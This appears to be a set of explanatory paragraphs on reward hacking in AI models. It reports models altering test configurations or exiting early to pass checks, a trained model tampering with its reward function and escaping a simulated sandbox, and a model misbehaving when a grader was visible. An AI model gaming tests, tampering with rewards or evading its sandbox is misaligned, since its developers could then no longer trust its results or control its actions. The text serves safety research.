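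The Meta researchers showed other models ten programs that one of their cheating models had written for different tasks, and then asked for a new program. The models were imitating code and received no reward for passing. With examples from the model that changed the test configuration, Claude Opus 4.7 produced confirmed hacks in 84.9% of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. With examples from the model that used the early exit, the rate for Claude Opus 4.7 was 18.6%. Hu and colleagues suggest that a configuration file looks like ordinary test equipment worth reusing, while an early exit looks unrelated to the problem.

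Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own environments that allowed cheating. Models had cheated in some of them during real training, and reviewers had identified the rest. In later simulations, the trained model was willing to tamper with its own reward function and break out of its simulated sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Anthropic's released models didn't misbehave to the same degree in the cybersecurity simulations.

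Another language model made up the result of every action in these simulations, so editing the reward function couldn't have altered any real reward. The model therefore did not meet the designer's conditions for tampering with the actual training process. The experiment is evidence of what the model might do with access to the real function, and the evidence is stronger if the model mistook the simulated function for the real one.

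Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that this model behaved no worse than the ordinary version on tasks that didn't involve hacking or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot, for example. But Anthropic could get it to misbehave on such tasks by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader visible. The model responded to signs of a grader as part of its situation, like the score on a video game screen, whether or not any learning would follow.

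Habits learned in training can also appear without any such sign. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that had never mentioned one. The habit had spread from environments whose instructions mentioned a reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a version from before the habit formed, and changed the environments. Changing only the environments would have stopped them from rewarding the notes but left the habit in the model's weights.
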